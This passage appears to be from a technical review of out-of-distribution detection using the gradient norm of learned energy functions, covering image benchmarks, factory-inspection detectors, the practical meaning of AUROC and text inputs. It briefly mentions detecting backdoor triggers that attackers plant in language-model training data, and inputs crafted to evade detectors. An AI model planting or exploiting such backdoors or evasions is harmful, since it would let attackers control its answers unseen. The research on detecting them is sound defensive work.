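| Network and score | SVHN | Textures | Constant | CIFAR-100 | Interpolated | CelebA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net, energy | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
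| U-Net, gradient norm | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Transformer, energy | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Transformer, gradient norm | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

With the U-Net, the gradient norm did better than the energy on five of the six datasets. With the transformer, it did worse than the energy on SVHN and textures, the two datasets in the May study, and its average was no better than chance. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the perfect score on constant images, possibly because Wang and Du don't specify how they made the images.

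The energy's AUROCs differ by at most 0.02 between the two networks, while the gradient norm's differ by up to 0.29. A likely reason is that small ripples in a learned energy hardly change its value but can change its slope a lot. A ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 that repeats every 0.01 units of distance can change the slope by as much as about 6. Two networks can therefore assign nearly the same energy to every image but have different gradients. However, only the transformer was trained with class labels, and each result comes from a single training run.

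The theory behind Equilibrium Matching supports a gradient test less than it first seems to. Wang and Du prove that the ideal gradient is zero at every image in a finite training set, but a detector needs small gradients at new normal images. *Give Me a Brake!* includes a Gaussian example where the ideal gradient is nonzero at almost every data point. Because the network isn't given the noise level of its input, it has to average the targets for all plausible noise levels, and only the target for a noise-free image is zero.

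Small gradients at real images wouldn't be enough to make the test work. The original version of Equilibrium Matching outputs the gradient directly. On ImageNet, its gradient norm near real images, divided by the square root of the number of components, fell to 0.22, while the energy variant's levelled off at 1.44. Yet for the original version trained on CIFAR-10, the output norm had an AUROC of only 0.24 on SVHN with the U-Net and 0.39 with the transformer. The house numbers in SVHN evidently tended to have even smaller gradients than the CIFAR-10 test images.

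## The 2026 factory-inspection detector that uses gradients in feature space

Most of the image detectors discussed so far differentiate the energy with respect to pixels. Elflein and colleagues found that energy functions detect OOD images more reliably when they take a classifier's internal features as input, but they used only the energy as a score. *ReFP-AD* (Lendering, Akdag and colleagues, 2026) uses the norm of the energy's gradient with respect to such features to find defects in manufactured items.

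The main benchmarks are MVTec-AD, which has 15 categories of objects and textures such as screws, capsules and leather, and VisA, which has 12, including circuit boards and macaroni. The training images show only items without defects. A defective item usually looks normal except in one small area, so the detector scores each patch of the image separately. It uses one model for all the categories in a dataset, which is harder than training a separate model for each. AUROCs in this section are percentages, as is usual in this field.

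### From an image to a map of gradient norms

The image first goes through DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed. An image of 672 by 672 pixels has 2,304 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and DINOv2 turns each patch into a vector of 1,536 features. The detector subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed from normal images of the same category. All categories share the later networks, but someone has to specify the item's category for this normalization.

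Standardization doesn't remove the correlations between features, so the vectors still vary much more in some directions than in others. This makes Langevin sampling difficult, because steps small enough for the narrow directions make little progress along the broad ones. Lendering and colleagues therefore train a rectified flow to spread the vectors more evenly. During training, they pair normal feature vectors z with samples u from a Gaussian that has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The flow learns a velocity v that carries points along the straight line from z to u by minimising

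‖v(t, x_t) − (u − z)‖², where x_t = (1 − t)z + tu.

The detector moves a new vector by following this velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 in ten steps. The loss resembles the one in the first phase of Energy Matching, but the detector uses the flow only to compute new coordinates.

A third network assigns an energy E(u) to each transported vector. It learns from Langevin samples in the same way as JEM, with 60 sampling steps per update. The loss also includes 10 times the mean squared gradient norm at normal vectors. The anomaly score of a patch is then

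‖∇_u E(u)‖.

The detector enlarges and smooths the grid of patch scores to produce a map of likely defects. The score for the whole image is the average of the highest 1% of values in the map.

The detector differentiates the energy with respect to the 1,536 components of u, not the pixels, so the backward pass goes through the energy network and stops before the flow and DINOv2. The norm therefore measures how steeply the energy changes with the transported features, even in directions that no change to the image could produce. Differentiating with respect to z instead would multiply the gradient by the transpose of the flow's Jacobian matrix, which could change the ranking of patches.

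Lendering and colleagues justify the score as Zhai and colleagues did in 2016, by saying that normal samples concentrate near energy minima. Typical samples from a high-dimensional density don't concentrate there, but the gradient penalty may make the claim roughly true here. If the flow worked perfectly, normal vectors would have a length of about 0.1 × √1536 ≈ 3.9. The Langevin noise is a tenth of the standard size, so the correct energy for these vectors is ½‖u‖² instead of 50‖u‖². Its gradient norm would also be about 3.9, and the penalty would add about 10 × 3.9² ≈ 154 to the loss, while the average energy is only about 8. Training should therefore produce an energy that is much flatter around normal vectors than the correct one.

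### The flow and the sampler

The image AUROC was 98.6% on MVTec-AD and 97.3% on VisA. The strongest density model that Lendering and colleagues list for comparison, a normalizing flow called HGAD, scored 98.4% and 97.1%. They also tested several changes to their own detector:

| Version | MVTec-AD | VisA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full detector | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| No flow | 91.1% | 87.0% |
| Flow chosen by its training loss | – | 73.05% |
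| Standard Langevin sampler | – | 75.3% |
| Length of the transported vector, no energy | 97.51% | 96.18% |

The flow helps, but training it for longer can give worse results than leaving it out. Its loss kept falling during a run of 250 epochs, yet the checkpoint chosen by that loss gave an AUROC of only 73.05% on VisA. Lendering and colleagues instead choose the checkpoint at which the transported vectors are spread most evenly, with weak correlations and few extreme lengths. They also require the distances between vectors to have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 with the original distances. This selection needs no images of defects.

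They explain this by saying that too much training distorts the distances between vectors. This is consistent with Le Lan and Dinh's argument that even a map that makes the normal data perfectly Gaussian can place anomalies among the normal data.

The detector also depends heavily on the sampler. With 10 Langevin steps per update, the AUROC on MVTec-AD was 54.7%, barely better than chance. It rose to 98.2% with 20 steps, 98.5% with 40 and 98.6% with 80. The full detector adjusts the step size for each component, using a running average of its squared gradient. Without this adjustment, the AUROC on VisA fell to 75.3%, even after the researchers tuned the simpler sampler over the same range of settings.

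In both failures, the gradient norm did far worse than the length of the energy network's input vector. The features already contained the information needed to find most defects, and a badly trained energy function lost it. A factory with no examples of defects couldn't measure the AUROC, so it might not notice the failure.

### What the energy adds to the length

The flow is a nonlinear attempt at whitening. If it succeeded completely and the energy network learned the correct energy, the gradient norm would rank patches exactly as the length ‖u‖ does, as with whitened Gaussian data. The length alone should therefore do nearly as well as the gradient norm, and it does, trailing by 1.09 points on MVTec-AD and 1.14 on VisA.

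Much of this lead comes from a few difficult categories:

| Category | AUROC, length | AUROC, gradient norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screws (MVTec-AD) | 82.84% | 89.92% |
| Capsules (MVTec-AD) | 89.43% | 95.85% |
| Second macaroni category (VisA) | 85.69% | 93.06% |

Screws and capsules account for more than four-fifths of the net gain over the 15 MVTec-AD categories, so the energy network made little difference on average to the other 13. The results have no error bars, so a one-point average gain is hard to judge, though gains of six or seven points on the hardest categories are less likely to be noise.

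Lendering and colleagues don't report how well the energy E(u) detects defects on its own. The detector already computes E(u) to get the gradient, so this comparison would have taken almost no extra computation. Without it, the improvement over the length shows that the energy network learned something useful, but not that the gradient is the best way to use it.

### Energy and gradient in related detectors

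Genc, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) did compare the energy with its gradient norm on MVTec-AD, but in pixel space (*Energy-Based Anomaly Detection and Localization*). They trained a separate energy network for each category on 128 by 128 pixel images. The average AUROC was 56% for the energy and 69% for the gradient norm.

They noticed that gradients were often large in undamaged areas too, so before taking the norm they standardized the gradient at each pixel, using its mean and standard deviation over the training images. This raised the average to 72%. The effect on locating defects varied widely. The pixel-level AUROC rose from 43% to 86% on leather but fell from 82% to 68% on toothbrushes. The gradient was clearly better than the energy here, but both were weak detectors. An ordinary autoencoder scored 75% on the same benchmark.

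In feature space, there is evidence for the opposite ranking. Micorek, Possegger and colleagues (2024), in *MULDE*, detect unusual events in video with a network that estimates the energy of feature vectors at 16 noise levels. They compared it with their own implementation of multiscale score matching, which uses gradient norms. Both methods processed the same kind of features, computed from whole frames:

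| Dataset | AUROC, gradient norms | AUROC, energies | AUROC, energies without extra penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShanghaiTech | 76.7% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| UCF-Crime | 64.5% | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| UBnormal | 70.3% | 72.8% | 71.3% |

The extra penalty keeps the energies of normal data small and accounts for more than half of the lead on ShanghaiTech and UBnormal. Without the penalty, the gap on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage, is still large. But when Micorek and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each UCF-Crime video separately and averaged the results, the gap between the full method and the gradient norms shrank from 14 points to 1.5. The gradient norms were therefore nearly as good at detecting unusual moments within a video, but much less comparable between videos.

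Micorek and colleagues blame the vanishing gradient between clusters, which they illustrate with a mixture of four Gaussians, but they don't test whether it caused the errors on real video. The comparison also uses separately trained networks, so it is less controlled than computing both scores from one energy function.

MPDR, the method in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, also works on features for factory inspection, but it uses the energy itself as the score. The EfficientNet classifier supplies a 14 by 14 grid of vectors with 272 features each, and the highest energy on the grid is the image's score. To train the energy, MPDR shifts vectors from normal images along a surface learned by an autoencoder, runs a few Langevin steps from there and raises the energy at the points it reaches. A single model for all of MVTec-AD had an AUROC of 96.0%, with 85.9% on screws.

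On VisA, Lendering and colleagues found MPDR's default sampler unstable. After they tuned it, MPDR scored 86.5%, which is 10.8 points below their own detector. This gap is weak evidence about how gradients compare with energies, because the two methods also use different features, energy networks and training procedures. Without the flow, the gradient detector scored 87.0%, almost the same as MPDR.

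### Simpler detectors on the same features

The quality of DINOv2's features may explain much of the detector's success. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, who also worked on the detector, had already obtained good results from these features with a very simple method. *SubspaceAD* (2026) takes one normal image per category, rotates it 30 times and computes the principal components of all the patch features. It keeps the components that explain 99% of the variance, and scores each patch by the squared length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside their span. The method needs no training, and its AUROC was 97.1% on MVTec-AD and 93.2% on VisA.

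This score uses only the narrow directions of the data, so the result is further evidence that they can be informative.

*One Subspace Is Not Enough* (Pröll and Hegenbart, 2026) groups similar patches into clusters and computes separate principal components for each cluster. With four normal images per category, it scored 98.58% on MVTec-AD and 96.21% on VisA. Both simple methods fit a separate model to each category, so the fairer comparison is with a version of the gradient detector that does the same. That version scored 99.2% on MVTec-AD and 97.7% on VisA. It used the full training sets and beat the four-image method by 0.6 and 1.5 points.

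Methods that reconstruct features with a trained decoder do better than the gradient detector when one model covers all categories. INP-Former++, the best of these methods in the comparison by Lendering and colleagues, scored 99.8% on MVTec-AD and 98.9% on VisA. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports 99.9% and 99.3% for another reconstruction method. On MVTec-AD, the gradient detector ranks a normal image as more anomalous than a defective one about 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% or 0.2% for these methods. Lendering and colleagues present their detector as a way to make energy-based training work on such features, not as a replacement for the best decoders.

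### Harder datasets and cost

MVTec-AD leaves little room for improvement, so Lendering and colleagues also tested two harder datasets, with larger networks and 150 Langevin steps per update. On Real-IAD, which has more varied products and defects, the AUROC was 82.5%, only 0.1 points above HGAD. On MVTec-AD 2, which has higher-resolution images, it was 72.4%, 5.3 points above MPDR, the next best. They compared only flow and energy models on these datasets. Pröll and Hegenbart report 93.03% on Real-IAD with four normal images per category, but they used one camera view and a separate model for each category, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

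The detector takes 299.5 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, not counting the time to compute the DINOv2 features. *SubspaceAD* reports that computing them takes about 226 milliseconds on the same kind of GPU, so the total would be roughly half a second. Lendering and colleagues consider the method better suited to offline inspection than to a fast production line.

The flow adds much more to the delay than the gradient does. Each of the flow's ten steps evaluates a network of 9.45 million parameters four times, while the energy network has 3.67 million parameters and needs one forward and one backward pass. Judging by these sizes, the energy and its gradient take only about 2% of the arithmetic after DINOv2, so using the length alone would save very little time. Reducing the images to 224 by 224 pixels would save much more because it leaves a ninth as many patches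 to transport, and the AUROC on MVTec-AD was still 98.2% at that size.

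## What the reported accuracies mean for a deployed model

An AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, but the operator of a deployed model has to deal with individual alarms. Suppose the model receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and the operator sets the threshold to flag 5% of normal inputs. The detector will then raise 495 false alarms whatever its AUROC, which affects only how many of the 100 OOD inputs it catches.

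To work out that number, one has to assume something about the scores. The simplest assumption is that normal and OOD scores both follow Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and share of OOD inputs caught = Φ(d − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and 1.645 is the threshold that 5% of normal scores exceed. The gradient norm of Energy Matching had AUROCs of 0.885 on house numbers and 0.641 on textures, which correspond to a d of 1.70 and 0.51. The table compares them with a much better detector, and with a stricter threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs and so produces 99 false alarms.

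| AUROC | Caught, 5% threshold | Alarms that are right | Caught, 1% threshold | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.641 | 13 of 100 | 2.5% | 3 of 100 | 3% |
| 0.885 | 52 of 100 | 9.5% | 26 of 100 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 95 of 100 | 16% | 83 of 100 | 46% |

With an AUROC of 0.885 and the 5% threshold, the detector misses almost half of the OOD inputs, and more than nine in ten alarms are false. The proportion of false alarms is this high mainly because OOD inputs are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the detector would catch 521 of them and raise 450 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be correct. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are.

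This calculation assumes Gaussian distributions because Wang and colleagues report AUROCs but not the score distributions. Without that assumption, an AUROC of 0.885 is compatible with catching anywhere from 0 to 93 of the 100 inputs at the 5% threshold. Real scores do depart from this assumption. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with textures as OOD data. The AUROC was 0.886 for the energy and 0.891 for the highest class probability. If the scores were Gaussian, a threshold that caught 95% of the textures would flag just under half of the normal images with either score. The actual threshold flagged 60% with the energy and 40% with the class probability.

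### Checking the test on a particular model

Someone who is considering the gradient norm for a deployed model could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the energy function and the layer at which to take its gradient. The free energy of an ordinary classifier is a risky choice because training doesn't fix it. The best layer depends on the data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, combined detection scores from four depths of a network, using weights fitted to OOD examples. The weights favoured shallow layers for some medical images and deep layers for ImageNet.
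2. Fix the preprocessing, including image size, compression and the scaling of pixel values. The OOD test images must go through exactly the same steps, or the test may only detect the difference in processing.
3. Compute the gradient norm on normal data that the model hasn't trained on. Training may have flattened the energy around the training inputs in particular, in which case a threshold based on them would cause too many false alarms. The sample should be large. With 1,000 inputs, a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal data could easily flag 3.6% or 6.4%.
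4. Check whether OOD inputs have larger or smaller norms, using several kinds of OOD data. The OpenOOD benchmark separates "near" datasets, which resemble the normal data, from "far" ones, as Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, explain. Both kinds are worth including, since people can't always tell which will be hard. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, found that most detectors for a classifier of apple leaves had about as much trouble with cars as with flowers.
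5. Compare the gradient norm with the energy and the highest class probability on the same inputs, at the threshold one intends to use. For a classifier, both come from the forward pass that the gradient needs anyway.
6. Set a one-sided threshold if the direction was the same for every kind of OOD data, and a two-sided one otherwise.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 after every retraining.

The operator should choose the direction in step 4 using different datasets from the ones used to estimate the final accuracy. Otherwise the estimate assumes that the operator already knows what the OOD inputs will look like.

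The last step is necessary because a new version of a model can perform its main task as well as the old one and still be worse at detecting OOD inputs. Yang and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned networks on images from a single visual domain, the features became less varied and the false positive rate tended to rise, even when the networks started from the rich features of DINOv2. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) reports that the checkpoints of an energy-based model with the best OOD detection weren't consistently the ones that generated the best images.

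The free energy's accuracy at detecting OOD inputs can differ greatly even between networks with the same architecture. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Gursoy and Mansard measured an average AUROC of 0.827 for the free energy, while Krumpl and colleagues measured 0.417, which is worse than chance. For the highest class probability, they measured 0.806 and 0.779, respectively. The two groups used different collections of OOD images, which may explain part of the gap. Their networks' logits may also have differed in overall level, which affects the free energy but not the class probabilities.

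A new architecture may reverse a gradient test's ranking of inputs too. GradNorm, which uses weight gradients, had an AUROC of 0.816 on Gursoy and Mansard's ResNet-50, but only 0.405 and 0.415 on two transformers, both below chance.

### One threshold or two

An operator who doesn't know whether OOD inputs score higher or lower than normal ones can use a two-sided test. If 2.5% of normal inputs lie above the upper threshold and 2.5% below the lower one, there are still 495 false alarms. The next table shows how many of 100 OOD inputs each choice would catch if the two groups were as far apart as an AUROC of 0.885 implies, again assuming Gaussian scores.

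| Normal inputs flagged | OOD norms are larger | OOD norms are smaller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% with the largest norms | 52 | 0 |
| 2.5% at each end | 40 | 40 |
| 4.5% with the largest norms, 0.5% with the smallest | 50 | 19 |

The two-sided test catches 12 fewer out-of-distribution inputs than a one-sided test when the operator would have guessed the direction correctly, and 40 more when the guess would have been wrong. On average it catches more unless the operator is at least 76% sure of the direction. For an operator who is fairly sure, the uneven split in the bottom row protects against a wrong guess and catches only two fewer inputs if the guess is right.

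When the two groups are far apart, as in the flow whose ranking reversed during training, adding the second threshold barely reduces the number of OOD inputs caught. The reduction is larger when the signal is weak. At an AUROC of 0.641, the two-sided test would catch 8 OOD inputs, compared with 13 for the one-sided test and 5 for flagging inputs at random.

A two-sided test also helps if some kinds of OOD inputs have larger norms than normal data and others have smaller ones. A published AUROC for the gradient norm is normally for the one-sided test, so anyone using two thresholds has to measure the two-sided accuracy separately. One way is to score each input by how far its norm's percentile among normal data is from the 50th.

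### Computing time, access and image processing

The backward pass for the gradient takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass and needs extra memory. Gursoy and Mansard's timings on a CIFAR-10 benchmark give a rough idea of the extra time. The highest class probability took 25.6 seconds in total, and the energy took 26.9. ODIN, which runs two forward passes and one backward pass to the pixels, took 39.1. The input-gradient norm needs one forward pass fewer than ODIN, so its time should fall between those of the energy and ODIN. These totals aren't precise, since the highest logit took only 19.2 seconds even though it needs the same forward pass as the highest class probability. The factory-inspection detector was much slower mainly because of its other networks.

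The operator also needs access to the weights, or at least a service that returns gradients. A customer who receives only class probabilities can use the highest probability as a score, and a customer who receives logits can compute the free energy, but neither can run a backward pass. Estimating the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take thousands of requests.

A new camera, a different resizing method or a lower JPEG quality could shift the gradient norms of ordinary images long after the initial check. For the Gaussian in the earlier examples, with 10 broad and 90 narrow components, if compression removed the narrow components entirely, the typical gradient norm would fall from 95 to 0.3 and the mean energy from 50 to 5. Real compression also removes mostly fine detail, but it is less drastic, and a neural network may respond to it differently. An operator should measure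 the thresholds again after any such change, as after a retraining.

### Text inputs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and first replaces each token with a vector of numbers called its embedding. One can take the gradient with respect to the embeddings but not the tokens, because a token can't change by a tiny amount. For a text of n tokens with d-dimensional embeddings, the gradient has n × d components.

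The norm of this gradient is harder to interpret than it is for images. Almost all points in embedding space correspond to no token, so the gradient partly measures the effect of changes that no edit to the text could make. A language model also assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, not a density to points in embedding space, so the identity between the mean squared gradient and the mean Laplacian doesn't apply. If every token contributes equally to the squared norm, a text four times as long has twice the norm, so a detector would also have to correct for length.

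A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found several related methods for text, but none that used the norm of an energy's input gradient to detect OOD text. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses the most similar method. It computes the gradient norm of the predicted class's logit separately for each token's embedding, to find backdoor triggers, which are words that an attacker has planted in the training data to control the model's answer. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) has the most similar purpose, which is to detect documents that are OOD for a search model. It uses the gradient norm of a contrastive loss, a training loss that pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart.

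Two methods are meant to detect false statements by a language model rather than unfamiliar inputs. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, add random noise to the embeddings of a question and measure the gradient with respect to the weights of the model's last block. Their score is high when this gradient is large and the noise changes its direction, which they take as a sign that the model has memorised a wrong answer. *Grad Detect* (2026) compares the weight gradients of each layer with reference gradients from labelled examples and passes the similarities to a small classifier.

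Methods in this area also differ on whether unknown classes produce larger or smaller gradients. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) works with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and trains the prompt vectors that CLIP receives in place of ordinary words. The gradient with respect to these vectors was larger for images of unknown classes, whereas GradNorm relies on a smaller gradient for such images.

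### Detectors that need no gradient

The gradient norm should be compared with simpler scores. For CIFAR-10, recent evaluations of ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers use the same two OOD datasets as the Energy Matching results. The table also gives the estimated number of OOD inputs caught out of 100 at the 5% threshold, under the same Gaussian assumption as before. The first three classifier results come from Gursoy and Mansard, and the last from Krumpl and colleagues.

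| Detection score | SVHN, AUROC | SVHN, caught | Textures, AUROC | Textures, caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy Matching, gradient norm | 0.885 | 52 | 0.641 | 13 |
| Classifier, highest class probability | 0.916 | 62 | 0.891 | 54 |
| Classifier, energy | 0.924 | 65 | 0.886 | 53 |
| Classifier, nearest neighbours | 0.923 | 64 | 0.935 | 69 |
| Classifier, PRISM | 0.958 | 79 | 0.967 | 83 |

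The classifiers learned from class labels and Energy Matching didn't, so this isn't a fair test of gradients in general, but it shows what an operator who already has a classifier could get without the energy gradient. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's features to those of similar training examples. PRISM, by Krumpl and colleagues, joins features from several depths of the network into one vector and finds the 512 principal components of the normal data. It multiplies a Mahalanobis distance within those components by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. PRISM added less than 1% to the running time when the network processed at least 16 images at once.

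Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors on OpenOOD and on medical and industrial benchmarks. Average AUROCs included:

| Detection score | OpenOOD | Medical | Industrial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| Energy | 0.701 | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.860 | 0.755 | 0.925 |
| PRISM | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

The two scores based on a classifier's outputs were close to chance on the medical images. On a set of wheat images, the energy scored 0.261, so it ranked most pairs backwards. PRISM isn't reliable everywhere either. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored only 0.688 on SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble the normal ones.

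Gursoy and Mansard found a smaller spread on four ImageNet classifiers. CADRef, which compares an input's features with what is usual for its class, had the highest average AUROC, at 0.871. GEN, which uses only the class probabilities, scored 0.862. Their own detector, TriScore, scored 0.827. TriScore combines the energy with two measures of how stable the prediction is, one of which uses a gradient at a late layer. They designed it mainly for images altered to mislead the classifier.

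Training the classifier differently can also help. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, limit how much any single weight in the last layer can contribute to a logit. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, this raised the energy's AUROC from 0.876 to 0.916 on near datasets and from 0.912 to 0.946 on far ones. There was almost no gain on a 200-class version of ImageNet, where the AUROC on near datasets stayed at 0.825. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP and reports an AUROC of 0.918 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a pair on which many gradient-norm detectors have done badly.

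Shah's study of apple leaves is closer to an actual deployment. A ResNet-18 classified leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases, and the OOD data were cars, textures and flowers. The highest class probability had AUROCs of 0.482, 0.775 and 0.415 on these three sets, and the energy had 0.516, 0.777 and 0.404. These differences are small, and the energy did worse on flowers, although Shah calls it a meaningful improvement. Fine-tuning the energy with 1,600 unrelated images as examples of outliers raised the AUROCs to 0.938, 0.942 and 0.952, while accuracy on the leaves fell only from 93.4% to 92.3%.

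The original network's features already contained much of the information needed. The distance to the five nearest training examples in feature space had an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, without any outlier images. (For the highest class probability on flowers, the paper's text gives 0.58 instead of the 0.415 in its table. The two add up to about 1, which suggests a reversed sign in one of them, but both are well below 0.81.)

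### Crafted inputs and running systems

OOD detectors are mostly designed for inputs that are unusual by accident. A literature search found no evaluation of the energy's input-gradient norm against inputs crafted to evade it. Gursoy and Mansard studied a different detector and found that someone with full knowledge of it could craft inputs that mostly passed as normal. Nearly all of these inputs also got past several standard scores, including the energy and the highest class probability. Until someone runs such a test on the gradient norm, an operator shouldn't count it as protection against deliberate evasion.

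The search also found no documented use of the gradient norm in a running system. The factory-inspection detector comes closest, but Lendering and colleagues tested it on benchmark images, not on a production line. Companies often keep their monitoring methods private, so some may be using the test already. Still, there are no public figures on how many false alarms it causes in daily use or how often its thresholds need adjusting.
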